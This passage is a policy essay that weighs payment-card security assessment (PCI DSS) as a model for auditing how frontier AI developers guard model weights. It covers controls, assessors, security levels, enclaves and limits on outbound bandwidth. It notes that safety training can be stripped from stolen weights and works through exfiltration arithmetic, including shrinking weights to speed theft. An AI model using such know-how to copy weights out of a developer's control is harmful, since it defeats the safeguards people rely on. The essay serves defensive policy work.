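# Payment-card security assessment as a model for auditing how AI developers protect frontier model weights

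## How card security assessment works, and why it is compared with protecting model weights

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security requirements for organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data. The PCI Security Standards Council (the PCI Council), which five card companies founded, writes the standard and licenses the assessors who check businesses against it. The card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, make compliance a condition of accepting their cards. No government agency runs the system, but it covers businesses from corner shops to airlines and payment processors.

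Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, also hold data that thieves want. Their model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run and modify the model. A few writers on AI policy have pointed to the card regime as a precedent for making these companies secure their models. Whether it could be used to audit how developers store, access and log their weights depends on how the regime works, which is easiest to explain by starting with a single payment.

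### One payment, four parties

When a shopper taps a card in a shop, known as the merchant, the shop's terminal sends the card number and the amount to the acquirer, the bank that gives the merchant access to the card networks. The acquirer passes the request to the card brand, the network whose logo is on the card, and the brand routes it to the issuer, the bank that gave the shopper the card. The issuer approves or declines, and the answer returns along the same path within seconds. Later, the issuer pays the acquirer through the brand's network, and the acquirer credits the merchant with the amount less a fee, which Visa's *The power of the network* calls the "merchant discount".

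The shop ordinarily contracts with its acquirer, a bank that has agreed to follow the card brand's rules. A brand that wants better security from a shop therefore has to ask the acquirer for it, so the shop's compliance papers go to the bank.

Suppose a thief now breaks into the shop's systems and copies a hundred thousand card numbers. The shop still has its shoes and its takings. The thief, or whoever buys the numbers, uses them to buy things elsewhere. Cardholders who notice the charges generally get their money back from the issuer, which also pays for replacement cards. For online purchases, the issuer can often recover the loss from the seller that accepted the payment, which may not be the shop that leaked the data. That shop pays little unless someone requires it to.

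*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, traces the card regime to the problem of weak links. In a payment system, as in an electricity grid, one careless member can harm the rest, and firms in competitive markets tend to put off security spending. A common standard is one way to deal with this problem.

### From five programmes to one standard

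Card fraud rose in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and each card brand responded with its own security programme. Visa had the Cardholder Information Security Program, Mastercard had Site Data Protection, and American Express, Discover and the Japanese brand JCB had theirs. The programmes had similar aims but different requirements and ways of checking them, which was inconvenient for merchants that accepted several brands. Version 1.0 of a common standard came out in December 2004.

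It is a little unclear how many of the card brands shared the standard at that point. Around 2005 the payment processor Global Payments described the new requirements as a collaboration between Visa and Mastercard. A security newsletter item, reprinted as Microsoft's *Payment Card Industry Standards Updated* (2006), dated the first agreement among all five brands to September 2006. It seems fair to say that the document dates from 2004 and the institution behind it from 2006.

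The five brands announced the PCI Council on 7 September 2006, in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006). The Council was to maintain the standard, set common audit procedures and certify assessors, so that one approval would satisfy all five brands. It also released version 1.1 of the standard that day. According to the newsletter item, one of the changes was to replace vague words such as "regularly" with intervals such as "quarterly". Specific intervals let an assessor check whether a company complied, instead of arguing about what counts as "regularly".

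When the card brands founded the PCI Security Standards Council, each kept its own compliance programme. The Council still neither enforces its standards nor monitors compliance, according to its *About Us* page. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data* describes the same division, in which the Council owns the standard and Visa runs all enforcement and validation for its own network. The Council is not independent of the brands, because its policy-setting Executive Committee consists of representatives of the founding companies and of later "strategic" members. Merchants, banks and other participants elect a board that advises.

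### The yearly cycle

A large merchant goes through the same steps in order every year. The steps below follow version 4.0.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which groups its detailed controls under twelve principal requirements.

The assessor first confirms the scope of the assessment, which covers the people, processes and systems that handle card data (together, the cardholder data environment) and any others that could affect its security. The assessor then checks each applicable requirement by reading documents and logs, watching people and systems at work, and interviewing staff. Controls that the merchant has planned but not yet installed count as absent.

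The assessor records the findings for each requirement in a Report on Compliance, using a template that the Council prescribes. A second document, the Attestation of Compliance, is a short signed summary. If the assessor finds gaps, the merchant may have to close them, after which the assessor tests again and issues an updated report.

A detailed account of a company's defences could help an attacker get past them, so the Council lets companies treat the full report as sensitive. It does not regard the shorter attestation as sensitive, and it expects service providers, the outside firms that handle card data for merchants, to show theirs to customers. An AI developer would have at least as good a reason to keep its full report private, and would just as clearly need a short version that outsiders can see.

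The merchant sends its validation documents to the acquirer. Under the rules in Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the acquirer must review the report and tell Mastercard the compliance status of each of its larger merchants twice a year. Mastercard does not accept validation documents directly from merchants. It also rejects attestations that cover only a partial assessment and certificates that are not on the Council's official forms.

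Some checking continues between the annual assessments. Visa's *Data Security Compliance & PCI DSS Merchant Levels* pairs the yearly duties with a quarterly network scan by an Approved Scanning Vendor, a separate kind of firm that the Council also approves.

### Who may assess itself

Visa's *Compliance Validation* distinguishes the duty to comply with the standard from the duty to prove compliance. Everyone who handles card data must comply, but how much proof a merchant must provide depends mainly on how many card transactions it processes in a year.

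Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI* places merchants in Level 1, the top tier, if they handle more than six million Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year. It also includes any merchant that meets Visa's Level 1 criteria and any other that Mastercard chooses to add. Visa's threshold is also six million, according to American Banker's *Visa Updates PCI Compliance Data* and a comparison table from BSI, the British standards body. The same table gives 2.5 million for American Express and one million for JCB. Because the thresholds are based on the number of payments rather than their value, a busy coffee chain can be in a higher tier than a jeweller. Schuman (2006) reported in *Visa Changes Retail Security Rules* that in July 2006 Visa began to count all transactions instead of only online purchases, which moved more retailers into the stricter tiers.

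Tiering lets the card brands focus on the merchants that handle the most transactions. American Banker reported, in undated figures, that about 1,250 US merchants processed more than a million Visa transactions a year, and that the Level 1 merchants among them handled about half of Visa's total. There are so few frontier AI developers that tiers wouldn't be needed to ration assessors' time, but they might still make sense because some models would be more dangerous if stolen than others.

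Even one of the world's largest retailers could satisfy both Visa and Mastercard without an outside assessor, although people often describe Level 1 as the tier that requires one. The usual outside assessor is a Qualified Security Assessor (QSA), a person or firm that the Council has licensed. Visa also accepts a report from a merchant's internal auditor if an officer of the company signs it. Mastercard accepts one from an Internal Security Assessor, an employee whom the Council has certified to assess the employer. Both of Mastercard's documents allow this, but they differ on a further option. The programme page allows an executive officer to sign the attestation unless a law or regulation forbids it, while the 2024 FAQ lists only the two kinds of certified assessor.

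The firm requirement for an outside assessor applies to service providers. Mastercard requires a QSA for every large one, including all third-party processors and payment gateways, whatever their volume. These companies handle card data for many merchants, so a failure at one of them spreads widely. This rule is a better precedent for frontier developers than the rule for merchants, if either is, because the harm from losing model weights would also fall largely on other people.

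Merchants below the top tier usually assess themselves. Level 2 merchants, which have between one and six million Mastercard transactions, fill in an annual questionnaire, some versions of which require a certified assessor, either internal or external. Level 3 merchants also fill in a questionnaire. Level 4 merchants, the many small shops, must comply but do not have to prove it to Mastercard. Visa waives the yearly proof for eligible merchants of any size that put at least 75% of their transactions through chip terminals, validated encryption or tokens that stand in for the card number.

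### What an attestation is worth

The PCI Security Standards Council describes its requirements as a minimum set, and Mastercard calls them a "minimum baseline". A company can meet all of these requirements and still lose its data if they are too weak to stop an attacker.

An attestation also has a date, but the assessment covers more than the company's state on that day. For a task due every three months, the assessor must see that the company did it at least four times in the past year. A company facing a requirement for the first time need only show that it did the task once in the most recent period and has written procedures for continuing. In either case, the assessor's conclusion covers the past. The company is responsible for keeping the controls running until the next assessment, and the Council gives several pages of advice on building them into everyday work.

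Compliance often lapses between annual validations. Verizon's 2018 *Payment Security Report* found that 47.5% of organisations fell short of full compliance when checked partway between them. Visa nonetheless requires full compliance at all times. Even if a merchant has a past attestation, investigators check after a breach whether it met the standard before and at the time of the theft, and Visa may waive its penalties if they find no evidence that the merchant fell short.

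An assessor who signs off a merchant claims only that the required controls were in place at the time of the assessment. The card industry can tolerate the gap between that claim and actual security partly because an issuer that learns of a stolen card number cancels it, which makes the thief's copy useless.

### Model weights and the five security levels

A developer cannot cancel stolen model weights the way a bank can cancel a stolen card. The weights of a large AI model are a very big file of numbers, set by training that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they hold what the model has learned to do. Copying them costs almost nothing. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

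A thief with that file and suitable hardware can run the model offline and pass on further copies, and the developer cannot monitor this use or stop it by banning an account. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is copied with the weights, but it is easy to remove. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with a small amount of further training. Stolen weights have no expiry date. As newer models overtake a stolen one, its commercial value may fall, but it can still do any harm it could do on the day of the theft.

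The likely thieves also differ, since card numbers mostly interest criminals who want money, while a frontier model might interest a government willing to spend years getting it. An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker that the defences should be able to stop. Mitch and colleagues used the report to guide their interviews on AI security.

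| Level | Strongest attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber units in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

Under PCI DSS, an assessor checks whether a company has the controls on a list. The security levels instead depend on whether a company's defences would hold against a given attacker, which is harder for an assessor to establish but closer to what the public would want to know.

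### Where the comparison comes from

Few published works compare the card regime with AI security, and those that do so are brief. An early example is a 2023 policy proposal by three students for securing frontier models. They wanted companies to adopt a common set of security practices, voluntarily at first, with government regulation by 2030. To show that an industry can organise itself in this way, they cited the PCI Council, in part of one sentence, as a strong example of standard creation and self-enforced adoption. "Self-enforced" needs qualification, because the Council sets the standard but the pressure to adopt it comes from the card brands, which control access to card payments that merchants cannot easily do without. The students did not think self-regulation would last, since any one company could gain an edge by spending less on security.

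RAND's 2025 study is the more substantial source. Mitch and colleagues examined US security regimes for areas such as nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records and defence contractors (seven regimes according to the text, eight in the overview table). PCI DSS is the only one that industry oversees alone. The electricity grid comes closest. An industry body wrote its own standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them, and in 2005 Congress gave that body the legal power to penalise those that fell short.

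The study also suggests that a detailed checklist suits payments because merchants, processors and banks handle similar data in similar technical environments, so one set of specific instructions can fit them all. Whether frontier developers are similar enough for that is an open question. Mitch and colleagues found no shared security standard among the leading companies. The security frameworks published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mixture of sources, including US government guidance, international standards and RAND's own levels. The card brands also lacked a shared standard before 2004.

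Mitch and colleagues say that they do not offer their cases as best practices to copy, and that public data on the covered companies' security was too scarce to show which regime works best. They sketch industry-led certification as one of several options for AI, and expect it to deliver less security than government rules would. PCI DSS is therefore relevant as a working example of private enforcement at very large scale, but this does not establish whether it protects data well or whether its methods would suit model weights.

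RAND breaks a compliance regime into four elements: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification and enforcement. For weights, much of the difficulty lies in verification, so it helps to divide that element further and examine five parts of the card regime. The first is the standard, and whether controls written to stop card thieves can be adapted to stop a state. The second is scope, which matters because weights move through training clusters, research tools and rented data centres in ways that card numbers do not. The third is testing, and how much an assessor must inspect first-hand to give a useful opinion. The fourth is the assessors, who need rare skills and, in the card regime, are paid by the companies they assess. The fifth is enforcement, because AI developers have no obvious equivalent of the bank and card brand that a merchant answers to if it ignores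 the standard.

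## The control standard, for card data and for weights

Card assessors now work from version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS, which the PCI Security Standards Council published in June 2024. Version 4.0 expired at the end of that year. According to the Council's *Request for Comments*, work on the next version began in June 2026, when the Council asked the industry for comments on the current text, including ideas about AI.

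The standard groups its twelve principal requirements under six goals.

| Goal | Principal requirements |
|---|---|
| Build and maintain a secure network and systems | 1. Network security controls, such as firewalls<br>2. Secure configuration of every system |
| Protect account data | 3. Protection of stored data<br>4. Strong encryption of card data crossing public networks |
| Maintain a vulnerability management programme | 5. Protection against malicious software<br>6. Secure development and maintenance of software |
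| Implement strong access control | 7. Access only for those with a business need to know<br>8. Identification and authentication of users<br>9. Limits on physical access |
| Regularly monitor and test networks | 10. Logging and monitoring of all access<br>11. Regular security testing |
| Maintain an information security policy | 12. Policies and programmes that support the rest |

Most of these headings would suit any organisation with assets to protect from theft. The parts specific to payments are in the numbered sub-requirements, especially those under Requirement 3, where the rules depend on what card data is used for.

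The PCI Security Standards Council divides account data into two kinds. Cardholder data is the card number and the name, expiry date and service code that go with it. Sensitive authentication data is the full content of the magnetic stripe (or its equivalent on the chip), the three- or four-digit verification code and the PIN. A merchant may keep the card number if it has a business reason and makes the number unreadable. It must destroy the authentication data once the issuer has approved or declined the payment, even if the data is encrypted. Only issuers and the firms that support them may keep it longer.

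### Requirement 3.5.1 in full

Requirement 3.5.1 governs stored card numbers, and it shows how the standard builds a rule. A company must make the full number unreadable wherever it stores it, by any of four methods:

- a one-way hash, a calculation that turns the number into a string from which nobody can directly work back
- truncation, which permanently removes some of the digits
- an index token, a stand-in value that refers to a number held elsewhere
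- strong encryption, with procedures for managing the keys

A plain hash gives card numbers limited protection, because there are few enough possible numbers for a thief to hash them all and look for a match. Requirement 3.5.1.1 therefore calls for a hash that also depends on a secret key, which became compulsory on 31 March 2025.

The testing procedure has three steps. The assessor first reads the documentation of the system that makes the numbers unreadable, including the algorithms it uses. The assessor then examines data repositories and audit logs to check that the numbers are unreadable. Finally, if the company holds both a hashed and a truncated version of the same number, the assessor checks that nobody can combine them to recover the original, which the Council describes as fairly trivial for an attacker who has both. The rule covers backups and troubleshooting logs as well as the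 main database, so the second step catches a common mistake, where a company forgets that a payment program writes card numbers into its error log.

The rule and the tests come with a one-sentence objective: "Cleartext PAN cannot be read from storage media." PAN is the primary account number, the long number on the card.

A company can follow the rule without meeting its objective. Encrypting a whole disk uses strong cryptography, but the computer decrypts the disk automatically as it runs, so anyone who gets into a valid user account can read every card number on it. The Council addressed this in version 4 by adding Requirement 3.5.1.2, under which disk encryption is enough by itself only on removable media. In *Your Journey Through Key New PCI DSS v4.x Requirements*, Young (2024) presented the change to the industry as decrypting data only when there is a legitimate need. Similarly, if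 an AI developer says only that it encrypts its weights "at rest", an outsider can't tell whether someone who gets into a valid user account could read them.

### Two ways to depart from the rule

A company that does not follow Requirement 3.5.1 as written can still pass by using compensating controls or the customized approach. The PCI Security Standards Council published *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* in June 2026 because companies and assessors often confused the two.

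A company that cannot meet a rule may use a compensating control instead. For example, an airline's booking system might be too old to encrypt individual fields. The airline must then document the technical or business constraint and add other safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, such as isolating the system from the rest of its network and monitoring every connection to it. The assessor reviews the arrangement each year and includes it in the Report on Compliance.

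The customised approach is for a company that could meet the rule but prefers to reach the objective differently. Suppose a payment processor splits each card number into two random-looking shares and keeps them in separate databases under separate administrators, so that neither database holds anything readable. The standard has no test for this design, so the assessor must devise one. The Council expects the company's control to be at least as secure as the written rule, and warns that documentation and assessment will take more work. It reserves the option for companies with mature risk management, such as those with a dedicated department that can design, test and maintain its own controls.

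Under Appendix D of the standard, as reproduced by the website WithPCI, the company and its assessor should agree that the customised control fully meets the objective. A certified assessor, external or internal, must document the use of the approach. An assessor who helped to design a control may not assess it. This rule matters more here than elsewhere in the standard because the assessor devises the tests for the control as well as carrying them out.

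Some rules allow no customised version. One is the ban on keeping authentication data after a payment. The Council states no objective for this rule, so a company cannot claim to meet it by other means. A standard for weights could treat a few of its rules the same way to keep them from being negotiated.

The customised approach seems to suit frontier developers better than most merchants. There are few such developers, they employ strong engineers, and their systems are unusual and change often. It might even be their normal way of meeting a standard, with the written rules as a fallback. The assessment would then depend heavily on the wording of the objectives and on the assessor's ability to devise a hard test.

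### Why one checklist fits so many businesses

RAND explained the detailed checklist by saying that businesses in the payment chain hold similar data in similar systems. Requirement 3 supports this explanation. A card number has the same form in a florist's records as in an airline's, and both businesses mainly need it to take a payment. After the issuer approves the payment, a merchant may want the number for a refund or a repeat charge, but a token can often replace it. The people who write the standard can therefore list in advance the acceptable ways to handle card numbers, and the list will suit nearly every business. They also write each test once for use in thousands of assessments, which justifies the effort of producing a long and very detailed document.

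A standard for a handful of frontier developers would save far less work. The better reason to have one is that it would stop each developer from defining adequate security for itself and let outsiders compare developers.

It is harder to tell whether developers' systems are alike enough for one detailed checklist. All developers run their models on accelerators, the specialised chips for AI computing, which only a few companies make. But some developers own their data centres and others don't, and the same model may be in training at one site and serving customers at another. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from a US think tank, covers only data centres that have one owner and one tenant and that train frontier models. It warns that the problem "becomes fractal" once other owners, chips and uses are included. One detailed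 checklist might fit dedicated training sites, but it would probably need several variants to fit everything else.

### Existing control sets for weights

No published standard yet does for weights what PCI DSS does for card numbers, although several documents supply parts of one.

For the report that introduced the five security levels, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and drew up a benchmark set of measures for each level. It concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but the weights fill terabytes, and most people who use them do not need to read them. According to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, the recommended measures cover storage, physical security, protection of the weights in transit and in use, access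 and interfaces, and monitoring for misuse. An online list from RAND numbers individual controls, much as PCI DSS does. Under MW.SSI-1, for example, developers should store weights on secure servers and keep them off local devices.

Other authors start from general security standards, mostly those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. For unreleased weights, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a broad set of security outcomes, or an approximate equivalent. One such equivalent is the high-impact baseline of SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. The PCI Council has also mapped its own standard to the Cybersecurity Framework, in a document that Malone (2026) announced in July in *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity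 Framework 2.0*. This mapping makes it possible to trace a card control to a NIST outcome and from there to a control for weights.

The Foundation for American Innovation found that the common standards are still sound for ordinary computing but were not designed for AI training. Developers and data-centre operators must therefore either treat a training cluster like any other data centre or improvise their own controls. The Foundation recommends writing overlays, which supplement an existing catalogue of controls with whatever a particular setting needs. NIST is taking a similar approach with its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems and Cyber AI Profile. The Foundation wants such overlays to go further and address AI infrastructure and the people likely to attack it.

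The most demanding overlay so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts SP 800-53 to RAND's highest security level. It is a draft, version 0.1, and covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Its main idea is that every system that touches the weights must sit in a weight enclave, an isolated part of an already isolated network. The acknowledgements include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to the draft, being named there does not imply endorsement.

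The document closest in layout to PCI DSS is *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Each entry pairs a control with steps for an auditor, and one control requires an independent assessment at least once a year. The steps are much looser than those in PCI DSS. The auditor is to verify that the developer signs model weights and checkpoints, keeps them under version control and validates them before deployment, but this instruction is a single line at the end of a long entry on software development. The guidelines also cover bias, hallucination and licences for training data, so only a small part of the audit concerns the theft of weights.

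The Cloud Security Alliance's framework has roughly the right format, while the SL5 draft is more ambitious but has no tests of its own. NIST publishes assessment procedures for the base controls in a companion volume, but these don't cover the requirements that the task force has added.

### From card controls to weight controls

The table sets four areas of PCI DSS beside the nearest controls for weights. The pairings are an inference, since no official mapping exists.

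| Card control | Nearest control for weights | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Storage (3.2.1):** keep as little as possible, and check every three months that expired data is gone | Guard the places that store checkpoints as high-privilege systems (Foundation for American Innovation), and set a date for deleting each one | A checkpoint is also the backup for a costly training run |
| **Storage (3.5.1):** hash, truncate, tokenise or encrypt | Encrypt, and isolate weight storage from outside access (RAND) | Only one of the four card methods is left |
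| **Storage (3.6.1):** give keys to the fewest people and keep them in the fewest places | Hold keys inside the accelerator, where the host computer cannot reach them (Thiergart and colleagues) | A chip becomes a keyholder |
| **Access (7 and 8):** limit access to those who need it, and authenticate each user | Let staff use weights through interfaces that resist copying (RAND); require two people for weight operations and allow only approved, signed code (Thiergart and colleagues) | One person's need is no longer enough, and programs need permission too |
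| **Logging (10):** log and monitor all access, with automated review | Log and review all API activity (Cloud Security Alliance); account for the bandwidth leaving the enclave (Thiergart and colleagues) | Traffic inside a training cluster is too heavy for ordinary inspection |
| **Testing (11):** test systems and networks regularly | Test whether outsiders can extract the model through its API (Cloud Security Alliance); run exfiltration tests (Thiergart and colleagues) | A thief can copy the file or imitate the model from its answers |

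The Council's guidance to merchants on storing card data is "if you don't need it, don't store it!" The storage rule on keeping less data carries over most easily, and developers may gain more from it than merchants do. During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights, so that a crash does not waste weeks of computing. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards do not adequately cover the integrity of checkpoints or who may access them. A rule modelled on Requirement 3.2.1 would require the developer to list every place it stores checkpoints, justify how long it keeps each one, and verify every quarter that expired ones cannot be recovered. None of this needs new technology, and an assessor could check it with methods the card industry already uses.

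PCI DSS Requirement 3.4.2, which covers access, could apply to model weights almost unchanged. It requires companies to block remote staff from copying card numbers, except for people with documented permission and a business need. The assessor asks for the list of those people and inspects the settings that block everyone else. An assessor could just as easily ask an AI developer for a list of who may copy weights.

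The SL5 draft goes well beyond the payment-card standard. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must come from the most heavily vetted group of staff. The draft reasons that a private company's background checks have limits against a capable adversary, so no employee should be able to act alone. It also bans interactive coding inside the enclave, so researchers must submit code for testing and signing before running it on the weights. This is a greater burden for AI researchers, who try out new code all day, than it would be for merchants' staff, who seldom need to experiment on card numbers. To ease the restriction, the draft lets researchers, and the models they work with, run unreviewed experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, away from the weights.

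The analogy with card data works less well for logging. A merchant can record each time someone opens the card database, because each access is a distinct event at a known place. In a training cluster, thousands of accelerators continuously exchange pieces of the model over internal links that have no firewall or other inspection point where a monitor would normally sit. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that the usual monitoring tools can handle the volume. It also notes that there is no shared vocabulary for events such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering, which makes it hard to specify what a log should flag. A workable rule would probably focus on the few moments when weights cross a boundary, such as when someone exports a checkpoint, and exclude traffic within the cluster.

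A control standard for weights also leaves out secrets that are not stored in a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the techniques behind a model are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. The card industry has no comparable secrets to protect, because a stolen card number does not teach the thief a technique.

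### Weights have to stay usable

Three of the four methods in Requirement 3.5.1 remove the card number from the merchant's systems and leave a hash, a truncated number or a token, none of which can be used to make a fraudulent purchase. The merchant can do without the full number because it has already taken the payment. A developer cannot do the same with weights, because an accelerator answers a question by multiplying numbers by the weights' actual values. It could not compute an answer from half of the weights or from a token that refers to them. The developer can use the fourth method, encryption, but it protects the weights only until the chip has to use them.

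PCI DSS touches on data in use. Its guidance allows a merchant to hold authentication data briefly in volatile memory, as long as the merchant removes it once it has served its purpose. The data is then in memory only for a short time around each payment, whereas the weights of a model that serves customers around the clock stay in memory for weeks or months.

Copying the objective of Requirement 3.5.1 word for word would therefore miss most of the problem. A developer could make sure that nobody can read cleartext weights from storage media and still let any engineer with access to a running server dump them from its memory. A version written for weights might look like this (the wording is only an illustration):

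- **Rule.** The developer encrypts weights wherever it stores or sends them, and decrypts them only inside approved accelerators that run signed code.
- **Tests.** The assessor examines how the developer manages its keys, searches backups, checkpoint stores and researchers' machines for readable copies, and has someone try to read the weights from the host computer while the model runs.
- **Objective.** Nobody can read the complete weights outside an approved accelerator.

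This rule relies on confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only within a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. According to SecurityWeek, RAND wants it to be standard for weights. Thiergart and colleagues found that the hardware is not yet adequate. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host's ordinary processor, so the accelerator cannot keep the host out by itself. Chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. And no current product stops an attacker from combining several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. The draft mentions two possible remedies. One is a research design called Ascend-CC, which does not require the host's processor to be trustworthy. The other is to allow only operations verified in advance, alone and in combination.

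An assessor applying card rules today would have to mark this requirement as not met, since planned controls count as absent. Compensating controls exist for this sort of case. The developer has a legitimate technical constraint, because nobody sells the chip, and it can meanwhile offer a substitute such as shielded racks in rooms that nobody may enter alone. A yearly review would reconsider the exception as better hardware arrived. However, an assessor under pressure might accept a weak substitute year after year.

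### Limits on outbound data

Weights are easier to protect than card numbers in only one respect, which is their size. RAND expects the size of the file to make an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent. The arithmetic below uses illustrative sizes to show how much easier.

A thief stealing 40 million card records of 100 bytes each from a retailer would have to copy 4 gigabytes, or 32 billion bits. Over a connection of 10 million bits per second, that would take about 53 minutes. Copying a model whose weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, would take about 18.5 days over the same connection.

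| | Card records | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4 GB | 2 TB |
| Time to leave at 10 Mbit/s | 53 minutes | 18.5 days |
| Speed limit that would stretch the theft to a year | about 1 kbit/s | about 0.5 Mbit/s |

The retailer could not do business over a link of one kilobit a second, so it cannot protect card data by limiting transfer speed. Requirement 1 of PCI DSS therefore has companies decide which traffic may leave a network but does not cap the amount. An AI developer, however, could work with a limit of half a megabit a second. Partial theft is also more useful to a thief when the target is card data. A tenth of the card file is four million cards to sell, while a tenth of a model's weights is nearly worthless.

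The SL5 draft turns this into a control by requiring hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave a weight enclave. The cap must be low enough that stealing the weights would take too long to be feasible. Because the cap is physical, it holds even if an attacker has taken over the software undetected. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives, which an attacker would have to steal physically. The draft says these restrictions may rule out training one model across several distant sites, and lists this as an open question.

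A half-megabit link could carry about 300 model replies at once. This assumes that each reply appears at 50 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) a second and each token takes four bytes, so a reply uses 200 bytes a second. That might be enough for a research group using a model internally, particularly if, as the draft suggests, the developer strips out the model's lengthy reasoning and sends only the results. A public service writing a million replies at once would need 200 megabytes a second, and a link that fast could transmit a 2-terabyte model in under three hours. The draft states its assumption that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where this is false. It may well be false for a popular commercial product, at least if one enclave serves everyone.

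A thief can also shrink the file before sending it out. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the model somewhat worse, but it cuts the file from 2 terabytes to half a terabyte and the transfer time under the speed limit from 18.5 days to less than five. The thief would have to run a program on the weights inside the enclave to do this, so the rule that only signed code may run there makes it harder.

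RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter design, in which finished models run at purpose-built sites divided by data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. RAND believes such sites could be built today with proven technology. It accepts that their fixed software and limited connections make them unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

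### Prescriptive and outcome-based rules

PCI DSS prints a prescriptive rule and an outcome-based rule side by side for most requirements. The prescriptive rule, which companies ordinarily follow, specifies what to do, as with the four methods in Requirement 3.5.1. The outcome-based rule, given as the requirement's objective, specifies the result and lets the company choose how to achieve it.

Prescriptive rules are easy to check, and two assessors who look at the same system should agree. They suit companies with little expertise, including most merchants. But a company can follow the wording and miss the purpose, as happened with disk encryption, and the rule-writers then add another rule. Outcome-based rules are harder to satisfy on a technicality and work better with new technology, but they require an assessor who can tell whether the outcome has been achieved.

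Whether an assessor can check an outcome depends on how broad it is. RAND's security levels are too broad for an assessor to observe directly. The objectives in PCI DSS are much narrower. Each belongs to one requirement, and an assessor can check by inspection whether, for example, anyone can read card numbers from a disk. Objectives for weights would have to be similarly narrow to be useful in an audit. A good candidate is "No connection could carry the full weights out of the enclave in less than a year." An engineer can measure a connection's speed, and the objective still applies when the developer trains a model of a different size, because the speed limit is calculated from the size of the weights.

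The SL5 draft tells each organisation to calibrate the limit to its own model and its own view of the threat, without giving a number. Two developers could both claim to comply even if one's limit would delay a thief by a year and the other's by a week. PCI DSS is more specific where it can be. Requirement 3.2.1, for example, makes companies check for expired data at least once every three months.

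Mitch and colleagues expect the mix of the two kinds of rule to vary by regime. Their government-enforced regime combines prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed requirements, and explicitly aims to protect against states. They expect an industry-led certification, the option closest to the card regime, to consist mostly of prescriptive controls drawn from common practice, with some flexibility in how companies implement them. Common practice is a weak starting point for protecting weights because several of the most important controls are not yet in use anywhere.

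The card industry revises its rules slowly. Version 3.2.1 of PCI DSS came out in May 2018 and version 4.0 in March 2022. Bloomfield (2025), in *Latest Insights from the PCI Security Standards Council*, counted 64 new requirements in version 4.0, of which 13 took effect at once. The other 51 were only best practice until 31 March 2025, nearly seven years after version 3.2.1 was published. Even version 4.0.1, a small correction that added no requirements, came out about five months after its comment period, which the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1* dates to December 2023 and January 2024.

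The Council can give advice more quickly. In October 2026, *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) described new guidance for companies that use AI in payment systems. The guidance recommends, among other things, that a person explicitly approve anything an AI agent does with readable card numbers. But it is advisory and the existing requirements take precedence, so a company can ignore it and still pass its assessment.

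A seven-year process would be far too slow for rules about AI software. An overlay shortens it because its authors can change a few entries without revising the underlying catalogue. Narrow objectives shorten it further because developers can replace an outdated safeguard without waiting for a rule change. Neither helps much with buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to, but they warn that security features in accelerators take years to develop and that customers must state their requirements during chip design. For buildings and chips, a fixed, detailed rule published early would be more useful than a flexible one, because builders and chipmakers need to know what to make.

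## Whether a checklist can stop states, insiders and AI-assisted attackers

The card industry wrote PCI DSS to stop people who steal card numbers for money. These thieves have no reason to prefer one shop's customers to another's, so they will usually leave a well-defended shop for a weaker one. A government that wants a particular AI model cannot switch to a weaker developer, because only one developer has that model.

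### Why a common minimum works on thieves

Suppose the card numbers in a mid-sized shop sell for $50,000, and breaking in costs a thief $20,000 in time and tools. If only this shop improves its defences, so that a break-in costs $60,000, the thief will rob another shop and the card brands will be no better off. If every shop has to make the same improvement, theft is no longer profitable. The minimum standard only has to make theft cost more than the cards are worth. Since a card number is worth roughly the same wherever it is stored, one level of protection is enough for many businesses.

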